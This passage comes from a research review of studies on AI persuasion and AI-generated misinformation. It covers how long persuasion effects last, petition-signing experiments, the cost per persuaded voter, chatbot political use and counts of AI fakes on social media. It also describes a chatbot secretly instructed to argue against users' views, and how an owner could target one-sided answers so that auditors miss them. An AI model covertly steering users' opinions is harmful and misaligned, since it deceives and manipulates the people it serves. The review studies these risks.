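| Lin and colleagues, reported by Vargiu and Nai | Preference between candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues, yes-or-no answers | Views on immigrants' college fees | 5 weeks | About 40% |
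| Chen and colleagues, five-point scale | The same | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with experts | Views on British politics | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The two rows for Chen and colleagues come from the same participants, so how much of the effect lasts depends partly on how researchers measure it. Someone who moves from "disagree" to "agree" climbs two steps on the five-point scale. If they later slip back to the midpoint, they keep half of that change on the scale but none of it in the yes-or-no measure, which counts only support.

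AI's effects do not seem to fade faster than those of human persuaders. In the experiment on college fees, 56% of the video's effect on the five-point scale remained after five weeks, almost the same share as for the chatbot. In the contest with experts, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. This left the models only 1.5 points ahead.

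The effects also seem to fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards. If only 40% of an effect survived each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months. In the contest 14% survived, so most of the shift probably disappears within weeks, while a small part becomes a settled opinion. This comparison is rough because the monthly figures come from other experiments. But *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) also found a quick early drop. Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat about how Republicans think, and most of that warmth had gone a week later.

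Even a small remaining effect suggests that some people had really changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who had only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear would be unlikely to give the same answer months later.

A campaign might try to offset the decay by repeating its message. In the main experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot added arguments about a universal basic income to people's everyday conversations for eight weeks, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. These were passing mentions, though, and a series of full conversations might work better.

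Some effects have lasted longer. Costello and others followed up with people ten days and two months after GPT-4 had argued them out of a conspiracy theory, and found that the change had lasted. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports no detectable fading after two weeks among 400 people, but they rated their own humility. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found that shifts in moral judgment lasted two weeks, but it studied only about 50 people. Changes in political opinion may fade faster because people keep hearing the other side. The effects of accurate corrections can fade too. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that an AI tutor dispelled myths better than textbook passages did, but that its lead had shrunk two months later.

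None of these studies shows how long people keep a false belief that an AI has deliberately taught them. Costello and colleagues corrected their models' false claims about conspiracy theories right after the conversations, and in their first experiment the correction left belief 5.8 points lower than at the start. So people can readily give up such beliefs when a second AI rebuts the false claims within minutes, but they seldom get such a quick rebuttal outside an experiment.

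### The people who don't come back

Follow-up surveys lose participants. Of the 5,198 people in the experiment on college fees, 3,412 answered the second survey. The loss makes the results less precise and can bias them if the people who return differ from those who don't.

Suppose a conversation moves half its audience by 20 points and the other half not at all, for an average of 10 points. A month later the effect has halved, so the true average is 5. If 80% of the people it moved answer the follow-up, but only 50% of the others do, then out of 1,000 people the researchers hear from 400 whom it moved and 250 whom it didn't. The average among them is

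(400 × 10 + 250 × 0) ÷ 650 = 6.2 points.

It then looks as if 62% of the effect survived, when only 50% did. Researchers can avoid this error by calculating the immediate effect only for those who came back, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for the 2,782 people who answered their follow-up. In the example, the immediate effect among the 650 people who came back was 12.3 points, and the remaining 6.2 points are half of that.

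A more serious bias arises if the conversation itself drives people away. If the people the chatbot annoyed all refuse the second survey, those who remain will look more favourable than the comparison group even if nobody changed their mind. In the college fees experiment, about 34.7% of the people who talked to the chatbot missed the follow-up, compared with 32.1% of the comparison group.

This gap is too small to explain the result. On the question about fees, the chatbot's effect after five weeks was 6.9 points. If all the extra people lost from the chatbot group were opponents of the policy, removing the same number of opponents from the comparison group would multiply its share of supporters by 67.9 ÷ 65.3, or 1.04. If no more than half of the comparison group supported the policy, that share would rise by at most 2 points, leaving about 5 points of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues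 made similar checks, and the models' lead over people remained.

### Signing, giving and clicking

Some actions need only a short-lived effect. For example, a signature counts even if the person regrets it the next morning. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether AI can get people to act, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults.

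The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A model then tried to persuade them to sign it, without revealing this aim. A control group talked to a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

Afterwards, people who said they were willing to sign could open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and press the button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. In the first experiment, people could also donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, or raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times at 3p a click. At the end, they could redirect the money to GiveWell, which evaluates charities.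 The persuasive conversations had these effects:

- Signing the petition: 12.8 percentage points more people
- Leaving the money with the petition's organisation: 11.3 points more people
- Donating from the bonus: 4.9% more of the bonus, or about 8p
- Clicking to raise money: 2.3 more clicks

The effects were larger for the least demanding actions. The result for clicking, the most tedious task, was no longer statistically significant when a single petition about child poverty was excluded.

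In the second experiment, the conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. That experiment used a different mix of models, new persuasion strategies and two new petitions, so it is unclear why the effect was larger than in the first. Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments on petitions and found that their own effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. But they did not test human persuaders, so the result doesn't show how much AI adds to what a good canvasser could achieve.

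### Changing minds and getting people to act

The conversations that changed people's attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions. The correlation between their effects on support for the petition and their effects on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

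Fifteen and eight are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard calculation, the plausible range is roughly −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so either experiment could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

The results for individual strategies are better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with about 20 for the other strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. In the first experiment, the types of conversation that people said they learned more from also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but learning did not predict signing (−0.15).

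The likely explanation is that the conversations affected people differently. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. A model can change opponents' minds without getting supporters to act, and vice versa.

Experiments that measure only attitudes could therefore overstate the danger, because an opponent may become ten points more favourable but never act on it. They could also understate it, since a message that changes nobody's opinion may still prompt people who already agree to act. Understatement may be the greater worry for misinformation, because the people who consume the most false stories tend to share the stories' outlook already. An AI could do harm by urging those people to gather outside a particular building, even if it changed none of their beliefs.

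Belief and action are still connected. When Costello and colleagues had models argue for conspiracy theories, people whose belief rose more also tended to become more willing to post in the theory's favour (a correlation of 0.41). Their willingness to post still rose much less than their belief, perhaps because they feared for their reputation. Arguments against the theories made people less willing to promote them even when their belief did not fall. Most people would risk less damage to their reputation by signing a petition for a well-known charity than by promoting a conspiracy theory, so the results for petitions may not carry over to spreading falsehoods.

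### From a petition to a vote, a vaccine or a riot

Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and participants in these experiments could do it right after the conversation. A vote may come weeks later, after the effect has faded and the other side has made its case. Argyle and colleagues found that AI messages raised support for candidates who shared the messages' position, but they measured support in a survey rather than actual votes. Lin and colleagues' chatbots seldom changed how Americans planned to vote, even right after the conversation.

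Refusing a **vaccine**, unlike completing a tedious task, takes no effort. A model would only have to make people hesitate, so its small effects on tedious tasks don't rule out a larger effect here. But the decision has serious consequences, and a doctor or relative may argue the other way. Hackenburg and colleagues list vaccination among the higher-stakes behaviours that researchers still need to test.

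The best evidence on more demanding acts concerns small sums of money. About four and a half months after Claude had outdone professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 and could not detect any remaining effect of either the AI or the fundraisers. The AI apparently did not create a habit of donating, which matters for behaviour that people have to repeat, such as skipping successive booster doses.

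Rioting carries a risk of injury or arrest, and researchers can't run an experiment that encourages it. The closest evidence is VKontakte's effect on ethnic hate crimes, which appeared only in Russian cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. That fits the finding that AI conversations mainly moved existing supporters to act, but a person's willingness to sign a petition is very weak evidence that they would attack someone.

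## Do persuasive conversations reach people outside experiments?

A message can change someone's mind only if the person receives it, by encountering it and paying attention, and then accepts it. Chen and colleagues take this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers put the message in front of people and pay them to respond.

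It is tempting to correct for this by multiplying an experiment's result by the share of people whom the message would reach. But that can still overstate the effect, because people who follow politics closely receive the most political messages and are also the hardest to persuade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these people are half the population, that 20% of them talk to a persuasive chatbot, and that it moves them by 2 points. Only 2% of everyone else talks to it, but it moves them by 10 points. An experiment that made everyone talk to the chatbot would find an average effect of 6 points. Since 11% of the population actually talks to it, the predicted effect is 0.11 × 6 = 0.66 points. The true effect is less than half of that:

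(0.5 × 0.20 × 2) + (0.5 × 0.02 × 10) = 0.3 points.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments, which was hard to miss. Velez and colleagues tested what a company could achieve with a chatbot that promoted a view less obviously.

They built their own assistant, which worked much like ChatGPT and ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could bring over their preferences from the chatbot they already used, and they had four weeks to get used to the new one. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

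- **Stealth (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against the person's own view of a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **Single conversation (632 people).** The assistant had no such instruction either, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

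A universal basic income is a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Velez and colleagues chose the subject because few Americans have firm views on it and because it is easy to bring up when someone asks about jobs or money. The secret instruction limited the assistant to a sentence or two of argument, at most once per conversation. If no opening arose, the assistant was not to mention the subject.

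The researchers paid people in every group to have at least ten conversations a week, but chances to bring up basic income were still rare. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's version of the assistant, and the share rose to 60% by the end. People in the stealth group averaged about 65 conversations, about two of which mentioned basic income.

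Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also asked whether the government should pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month. The stealth assistant raised the share of people taking its side by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation raised it by 21 points.

The hidden instruction's measured effects are barely distinguishable from zero. The plausible range is almost exactly zero to 0.069 for the 0.034 estimate, and a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7 points for the 1-point change. The experiment is strong evidence that the hidden instruction worked far less well than an open conversation, but only weak evidence that it worked at all.

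### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

The stealth effect is an intent-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect on people who encountered the message, Velez and colleagues divided it by the difference in exposure between the groups. They counted only conversations in which the assistant actually argued its assigned side, which it did not always do when it mentioned basic income. The secret instruction raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, so the calculation is

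0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD.

Velez and colleagues give 0.068, presumably because they used unrounded figures.

This figure is less than a fifth of the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation, so limited exposure does not fully explain why the stealth effect was smaller. If the stealth conversations had been as persuasive as the open one, the stealth group as a whole would have moved by 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. Limited exposure therefore roughly halves the stealth effect, and something else reduces it by a further factor of about five.

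The models were persuasive enough to change opinions in a separate survey experiment, where a single conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. The likelier explanation is that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. In a stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words, while the open conversation had 212 words. Extra remarks didn't seem to help either. The third of the stealth group whose earlier conversations had suggested the most openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no more than the bottom third's.

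Some of the gap may also exist because persuasive effects fade. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many people had last heard the stealth assistant's arguments days or weeks before the final survey. Among people who had a conversation with a suitable opening within 24 hours of that survey, the estimated effect of a persuasive conversation was 0.14 SD, which is twice the overall figure but only about two-fifths of 0.36. These people were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

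### What users noticed

People in the stealth group were more likely than the control group to say the assistant felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could drive users away.

These differences look small, at less than 0.15 points each on a five-point scale, and the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as other participants did. They also sent about as many messages, although this is weak evidence because the researchers were paying them to use it. People noticed the open persuasion far more, rating that conversation 1.55 SD higher than a neutral chat for trying to persuade them. A company could make its chatbot more forceful, but many more users would notice.

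Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be for a real company. Views on basic income are less firmly held than views on most issues, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in prominent elections. Payments and suggested topics also created opportunities to persuade people that would not have arisen in ordinary use.

Other features could have made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained, and they did not use post-training, which can make models more persuasive, or have the assistant draw on biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only a month, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. Fewer than one in a thousand of those invited took part, and participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.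 The assistant argued about a policy rather than spreading falsehoods, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about misinformation.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to pay to get people into a conversation. Chen and colleagues estimated this cost using the effects they had measured in two survey experiments.

In the first experiment, on college fees for illegal immigrants, people watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for lower fees, discussed the fees with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the teacher moved attitudes by 0.35 points and Claude by 0.36. Whether Claude introduced itself as an AI or as a human participant made no detectable difference.

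The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Both Claude and the advertisements argued the conservative side on immigrants' college fees, transgender people's access to toilets and the minimum wage. They won over about the same share of people, though the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale.

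With persuasiveness about equal, the comparison depends on what it costs to reach people and how much of the effect survives outside the survey. For advertising, the calculation goes as follows:

1. In the first experiment, the video's effect was still about 5 percentage points after five weeks.
2. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of such an effect a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip would have in real life. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%.
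3. They used the lowest answer, which gives 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005 votes per viewing.
4. Practitioners put the cost of these advertisements at $50 per thousand viewings, or 5 cents each.
5. The cost per vote is therefore $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

A "vote" here means a person who comes to support the policy, since the experiments did not measure voting.

Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot, and assumed that every conversation would have the full 5-point effect. The last column shows the results if the effect is only 2.5 points.

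| Way of finding people | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote | Cost per vote with half the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 | $147 |
| The same, with a $1 payment to each person | $2.64 | $53 | $106 |
| Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies | $2.39 | $48 | $96 |

If the chatbot's effect were half as large, two of the three methods would cost more than advertising, and the third would save only $4 a vote. An effect that small is quite possible, because participants recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those recruited through Meta, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

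The comparison also assumes that the advertisement loses 99% of its effect outside the survey while the chatbot loses none. Some difference is reasonable, since a person typing replies is paying attention and someone waiting for a video to start may not be. But a conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a viewing. If both have the same effect in the survey, the chatbot is cheaper per vote only if the share of its effect that remains in real life is at least 48 times the advertisement's. If the median expert is right that the advertisement keeps 14% of its effect, advertising costs about $7 a vote, and the chatbot would cost more even if it kept all of its effect.

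Better models make the chatbot more competitive, but probably not enough. In the later experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer models were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video. If that advantage held, the share of the chatbot's effect that lasts would still have to be at least 32 times the advertisement's, rather than 48 times. Chen and colleagues chose assumptions unfavourable to advertising, so their $48 to $74 is better read as an optimistic estimate for chatbots than as a likely cost.

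They also argue that chatbot persuasion is hard to extend to large numbers of people. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, which would yield 5,500 votes if every one of them talked to the chatbot. On Meta's platforms, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1, which led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages. Showing it to 130 million adults, about half the country, would yield about 57,000 votes. A month of advertising on YouTube would reach 42 million people and yield 21,000 votes.

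These numbers only partly support the argument. Prolific is clearly too small, but a campaign would gain roughly one vote for every 2,000 people who saw its advertisement on either Meta's platforms or YouTube. Very few people talk to the chatbot, but it persuades many of those who do, whereas the video plays to everyone and persuades almost nobody.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

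A campaign would not have to recruit people to talk to a chatbot if they already brought their political questions to one. In the US, 49% of adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). But when the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterms, only 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

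Company data point the same way. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. Among American conversations, the shares were:

- Politics, public policy or social issues in the broadest sense: 5.75%
- Elections or voting: 0.51%
- Whom or what to vote for: about 0.01%, or one conversation in 10,000

A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If election conversations were spread evenly across users, about a third of people with 80 conversations would have at least one about an election (1 − 0.9949⁸⁰ ≈ 0.34). Pew's figure of 8% suggests that a smaller group has most of these conversations. If these are the people who follow politics most closely, as Velez and colleagues expect, they will be harder to persuade than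 the average participant in a survey experiment.

Other data sets show more political use. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who classed 5% to 18% of queries to Grok and ChatGPT as political. Most asked for facts, such as the date of the election, not advice on how to vote. A chatbot has little reason to argue when answering such questions, but it can still get the answer wrong. In tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, which Bode and Groome also describe, most answers about how, when and where to vote were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time.

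Conversations with AI about elections become much more common as an election approaches. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app on election day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in September. Most people wanted information, but for contests that get little attention, such as judicial elections and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide.

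A biased chatbot may have the most influence in those small contests. Voters have heard few competing arguments about a candidate for judge, and someone who asks for help on election day votes within hours, before the effect fades. The experiments on presidential candidates and national policies may therefore understate the risk in small contests, though the number of people affected would also be small.

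### Do people refuse to talk to AI campaigners?

Public dislike could also limit exposure, because people can ignore a campaign's chatbot or close the window. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk with them. The study randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a person or a chatbot, and whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them.

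On seven-point scales, people found outreach by a chatbot less acceptable than outreach by a person, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, by 0.55 and 0.48 points. An openly persuasive aim lowered opinions of the organisation by 0.38 and 0.40 points, although in the United Kingdom this drop was smaller when the outreach came from a chatbot rather than a person. Such an aim also made people feel much more strongly that the campaign threatened their freedom to make up their own minds.

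Yet people were no less willing to talk to a chatbot than to a person. The difference was 0.02 points in the United States and 0.03 in the United Kingdom, and both could easily be due to chance. Dislike of AI therefore seems more likely to damage a campaign's reputation than to reduce its audience. The risk to reputation might deter a political party, but hardly an influence operation that hides its identity.

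But people's stated willingness to talk to a campaign's chatbot is a poor guide to whether they would. Average willingness in both countries was just below the middle of the scale, but only about 1% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement started a conversation, even when offered a dollar. Most people seem to ignore these chatbots mainly for the same reason they ignore most advertisements, rather than because of their opinion of AI.

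### When use grows, or the owner does the persuading

The strongest reply to the evidence of low exposure is that it may soon be out of date. Chatbot use is growing, including for news. In August 2025, 9% of American adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, according to the Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Haner (2026) reports that the share has since risen, and 57% of the people who get news this way say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

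People also encounter AI's answers in search results, without opening a chatbot. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes, many more than the 8% who asked chatbots about the elections. A summary can spread an error widely, but it is a single short message and can't answer a reader's objections as a chatbot in a persuasion experiment does.

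A company that owns a chatbot also has its own users, so it would pay almost nothing for each conversation, while a campaign would spend $2.39 to $3.68. This is a good objection to the cost estimate, but the experiment by Velez and colleagues already gave the chatbot's owner this advantage. The effect was still very small, because the assistant had to wait for openings and then say little.

Even a very small effect might matter in a close vote. If the 1-point shift were real, half of all voters used the same chatbot, and half of those users did not already agree with its owner, the owner would gain

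1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 percentage points.

That would change the margin by half a point if everyone persuaded switched from the other side. But no single company serves every chatbot user, and the estimated 1-point shift could be zero.

An owner could also wait until users raise a political subject and then give them a one-sided answer, which the main experiment did not test. The side experiment on social media came closer to this, because the researchers paid people to discuss the subject with the assistant. It found an effect of 0.168 SD. With 8% of adults asking about an election, an effect of that size would average 0.08 × 0.168 = 0.013 SD across all adults. If half asked, the average would be 0.084 SD.

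Growth in use could therefore multiply the effect about sixfold even if the models don't improve. The larger effect would still be below the 0.12 SD by which X's feed algorithm shifted the views of people newly assigned to it. This estimate is based on the assumptions that one company answers everybody and that political opinions move as easily as opinions about social media. The effect could be larger if people who don't currently ask chatbots about elections are easier to persuade than those who do.

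Outsiders would have some chance of catching a company that used its chatbot for covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that such persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and look for changes. That would work best if the company pushed everyone in the same direction. A chatbot with data about its users could give one-sided answers only to undecided voters in a few districts, and an auditor with a new account might never see those answers.

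## How much AI-generated misinformation circulates, and does it spread differently?

Synthetic pictures and videos can reach people who never open a chatbot, because they spread through ordinary social media feeds. Nobody knows how many are circulating. Researchers can count false items that fact-checkers write about, posts that users flag and posts that detection software identifies, but each count misses many of them.

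### What fact-checkers find

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checking organisations, publishes a monthly count of its members' fact-checks. In September 2026, members in the EU and Norway published 1,525, of which 235 (15%) dealt with content that AI had created or altered (EDMO, *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance*, 2026). The share had been 12% in October 2025 (EDMO, 2025) and 16% that December (EDMO, *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise*, 2026), both records at the time. It was no higher in September 2026 than nine months earlier, even though the generators had improved.

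Britain's Full Fact saw a steeper rise. It suspected AI in 4 of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, although it cautions in *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) that this is not a rigorous count. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues put confirmed or suspected AI claims at 24% of Full Fact's output between January 2025 and March 2026. Both figures include suspected cases, and fact-checkers often can't prove that AI played a part, especially with audio.

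These percentages describe fact-checkers' work rather than everything that circulates. Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, and they may be more drawn to a striking new kind of fake than to another old photograph with a false caption. The items also vary greatly in importance. For example, EDMO (2026) attributes a rise in June 2026 mainly to a craze for AI-generated, often sexualised, videos of fans at the football World Cup.

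### What users flag

X's Community Notes provide a much larger sample. Users who join the scheme write notes on posts they consider misleading, and a note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, gathered more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts from January 2021 to January 2026, including notes that never became public. All the posts contained images or videos:

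| Type of misinformation | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine media in a misleading context | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited media | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated media | 16.3% | 12.8% |

Real pictures with false captions were the most common type throughout. Notes on edited media stayed roughly level, while notes on AI-generated media kept rising. The dataset contains 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025. Jumps often coincided with the release of new tools, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. Some of the growth must come from the notes system itself, because X introduced notes on media only in 2023.

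Keyword searches and an AI model assigned the labels. People who checked a sample agreed with 87% to 95% of them, depending on the category. Even a small error rate matters because the miscaptioned category is so large. If 9% of the videos labelled as miscaptioned belong elsewhere, they make up nearly 7% of all the videos, which is more than half the size of the AI category. Depending on the direction of the errors, AI's true share of the videos could be from about 11% to 19%.

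Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) found a much lower figure in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*. They studied 91,452 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 whose notes had been rated helpful. A language model read the notes and classed 5.06% of the posts as AI-generated. The sample included posts without pictures and ended before the latest video generators appeared, which explains some of the difference.

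Their own check suggests that the 5% figure is very uncertain. Three research assistants looked at 400 of the posts. On average they judged 75% of the posts in the AI group to be AI-generated, but also 22% of those in the other group. If they were right, the true share would be

(0.05 × 0.75) + (0.95 × 0.22) ≈ 0.25,

or five times the published figure. The assistants often disagreed with one another, so 25% isn't reliable either.

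Users' standards for judging what is AI-generated also shift over time. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) followed a Reddit forum where people guess whether media are real. The odds of users mistaking a genuine post for AI rose by about 16% a month. If note writers on X are growing similarly suspicious, the number of posts they call AI-generated could rise even if the amount of AI content does not. AI systems run by a few operators also now write a substantial share of the notes, according to evidence cited in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

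### What detectors miss

Detection software can check posts that no one has noticed, but it performs poorly on images from real feeds. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. The most accurate, GPT-5-mini, was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 97% for one algorithm on a test that used only images of faces.

The systems also caught fewer fakes as generators improved. One of them, RINE, detected 74.7% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025. If the true number of AI images had doubled over that time from 1,000 to 2,000, RINE would have caught 747 at the start and 786 at the end, an apparent rise of only 5%. It also wrongly flagged 30.5% of genuine images, so in an ordinary feed, where fakes are rare, most of the images it flagged would be real.

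Short texts are even harder to identify as AI-written because they contain too little evidence for a detector. An AI-written caption under a genuine photograph would usually fall under "misleading context" in the table, and none of these counts covers private messages or chatbots' answers. They are best read as counts of visible AI fakes.

### Likes, reposts and views

Both studies of Community Notes found that AI-generated posts attract more engagement than other misinformation. Chrysidis and colleagues added up each post's likes, reposts and replies and called the top 1% each month viral. They divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts, so a score of 1 means the category goes viral at the average rate. AI-generated images scored 1.56 and AI-generated videos 1.25, compared with 0.91 for miscaptioned images and 0.97 for miscaptioned videos.

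The 1.56 figure is based on few posts. The top 1% of images is only roughly 20 a month, and about five of those are AI-generated when one would expect about three. But the pattern held in most months, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

The extra engagement is mostly likes. Chrysidis and colleagues put reposts, replies and likes on a common scale and found that miscaptioned posts drew relatively more reposts and replies, while AI-generated posts drew relatively more likes. They call likes "passive" engagement, since people can like a picture without discussing it or passing it on.

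In Drolsbach and Pröllochs' data, likes outnumber reposts by about seven to one, so a virality score that adds them together mainly measures likes. After adjusting for followers, the type of media and other differences, they found that AI-generated posts received 34% more likes than other misleading posts, but only 11% more reposts and 10% more views. The difference in views, the closest of these measures to exposure, is modest.

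Even that comparison covers only posts that somebody flagged. The posts in Drolsbach and Pröllochs' sample had more than 200 billion views in total, an average of over 2 million each. An AI-generated image that 50 people saw would almost never be in the sample. If people are slower to suspect AI images, those images may have to spread further before anyone writes a note, which would make flagged AI posts look unusually popular even if the typical AI post gets few views. There is some sign of this, since AI-generated images got their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned ones.

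AI-generated posts may be popular partly because many of them are light. Drolsbach and Pröllochs had a language model rate a sample of 3,000 posts, and 30% of the AI-generated posts were about entertainment, compared with 17% of the others, while 2% were about health, compared with 9%. AI-generated posts were still more popular after the researchers adjusted for topic and tone.

The model rated 66% of the AI-generated posts and 62% of the others as low in potential harm. It rated 45% of the AI posts and 42% of the others as highly believable, but it also put slightly more of the AI posts in the least believable group. These differences are small, and a model's ratings are weak evidence of what people actually believe. A human assessment of British examples found similar levels of potential harm. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, Full Fact's summary of the work by Cunliffe-Jones and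 colleagues, reports that 66 of 112 items had little or no potential for consequences.

It isn't clear whether AI-generated misinformation comes mostly from small or large accounts. Drolsbach and Pröllochs say in their abstract that it is more likely to come from smaller accounts, but in their results the accounts posting it have an average of 950,660 followers, compared with 585,671 for accounts posting other misleading content. A few very large accounts can raise an average, so the typical account posting AI-generated misinformation could still be small.

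### Does writing with AI win attention?

The largest study of AI-written text on social media looks at ordinary posts rather than misinformation. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (2026), Wu, Ng and colleagues ran a detector on 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, from June 2025 to February 2026. The detector scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it.

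The detector labeled 23.2% of these posts AI-generated, but it also gave that label to 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT. If it still mislabels human writing at that rate, about 18% of the recent posts were AI-generated, or more if it missed some.

When the researchers compared posts by the same author, each 0.1 increase in the AI score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Popular authors using more AI can't explain this result, but differences between an author's posts might. Someone announcing a new business may care more about that post than about a link they share in passing, and so write at greater length, ask people to comment and get help from AI. The announcement might then have received just as many reactions and comments without the AI.

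Ten features of the posts, mainly their length and the absence of links, accounted for 92% of the association. This is equally consistent with AI leading people to write longer posts, which then do better, and with people turning to AI mostly when they are writing something long. Wu and colleagues say that their data can't establish cause. Researchers could test for it by randomly giving some authors an AI writing tool and comparing their later posts with everyone else's.

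The results on output are also ambiguous. Authors whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 between the first and second halves of their posting period posted 10.7% more often in the second half and got 5.6% more engagement per post. But authors whose scores fell by at least 0.1 also posted 4.5% more often, so AI can't be the only reason people post more. Propagandists may also differ from LinkedIn users. The heaviest AI users in the study wrote about politics in only 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the lightest users.

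### A bigger share of what?

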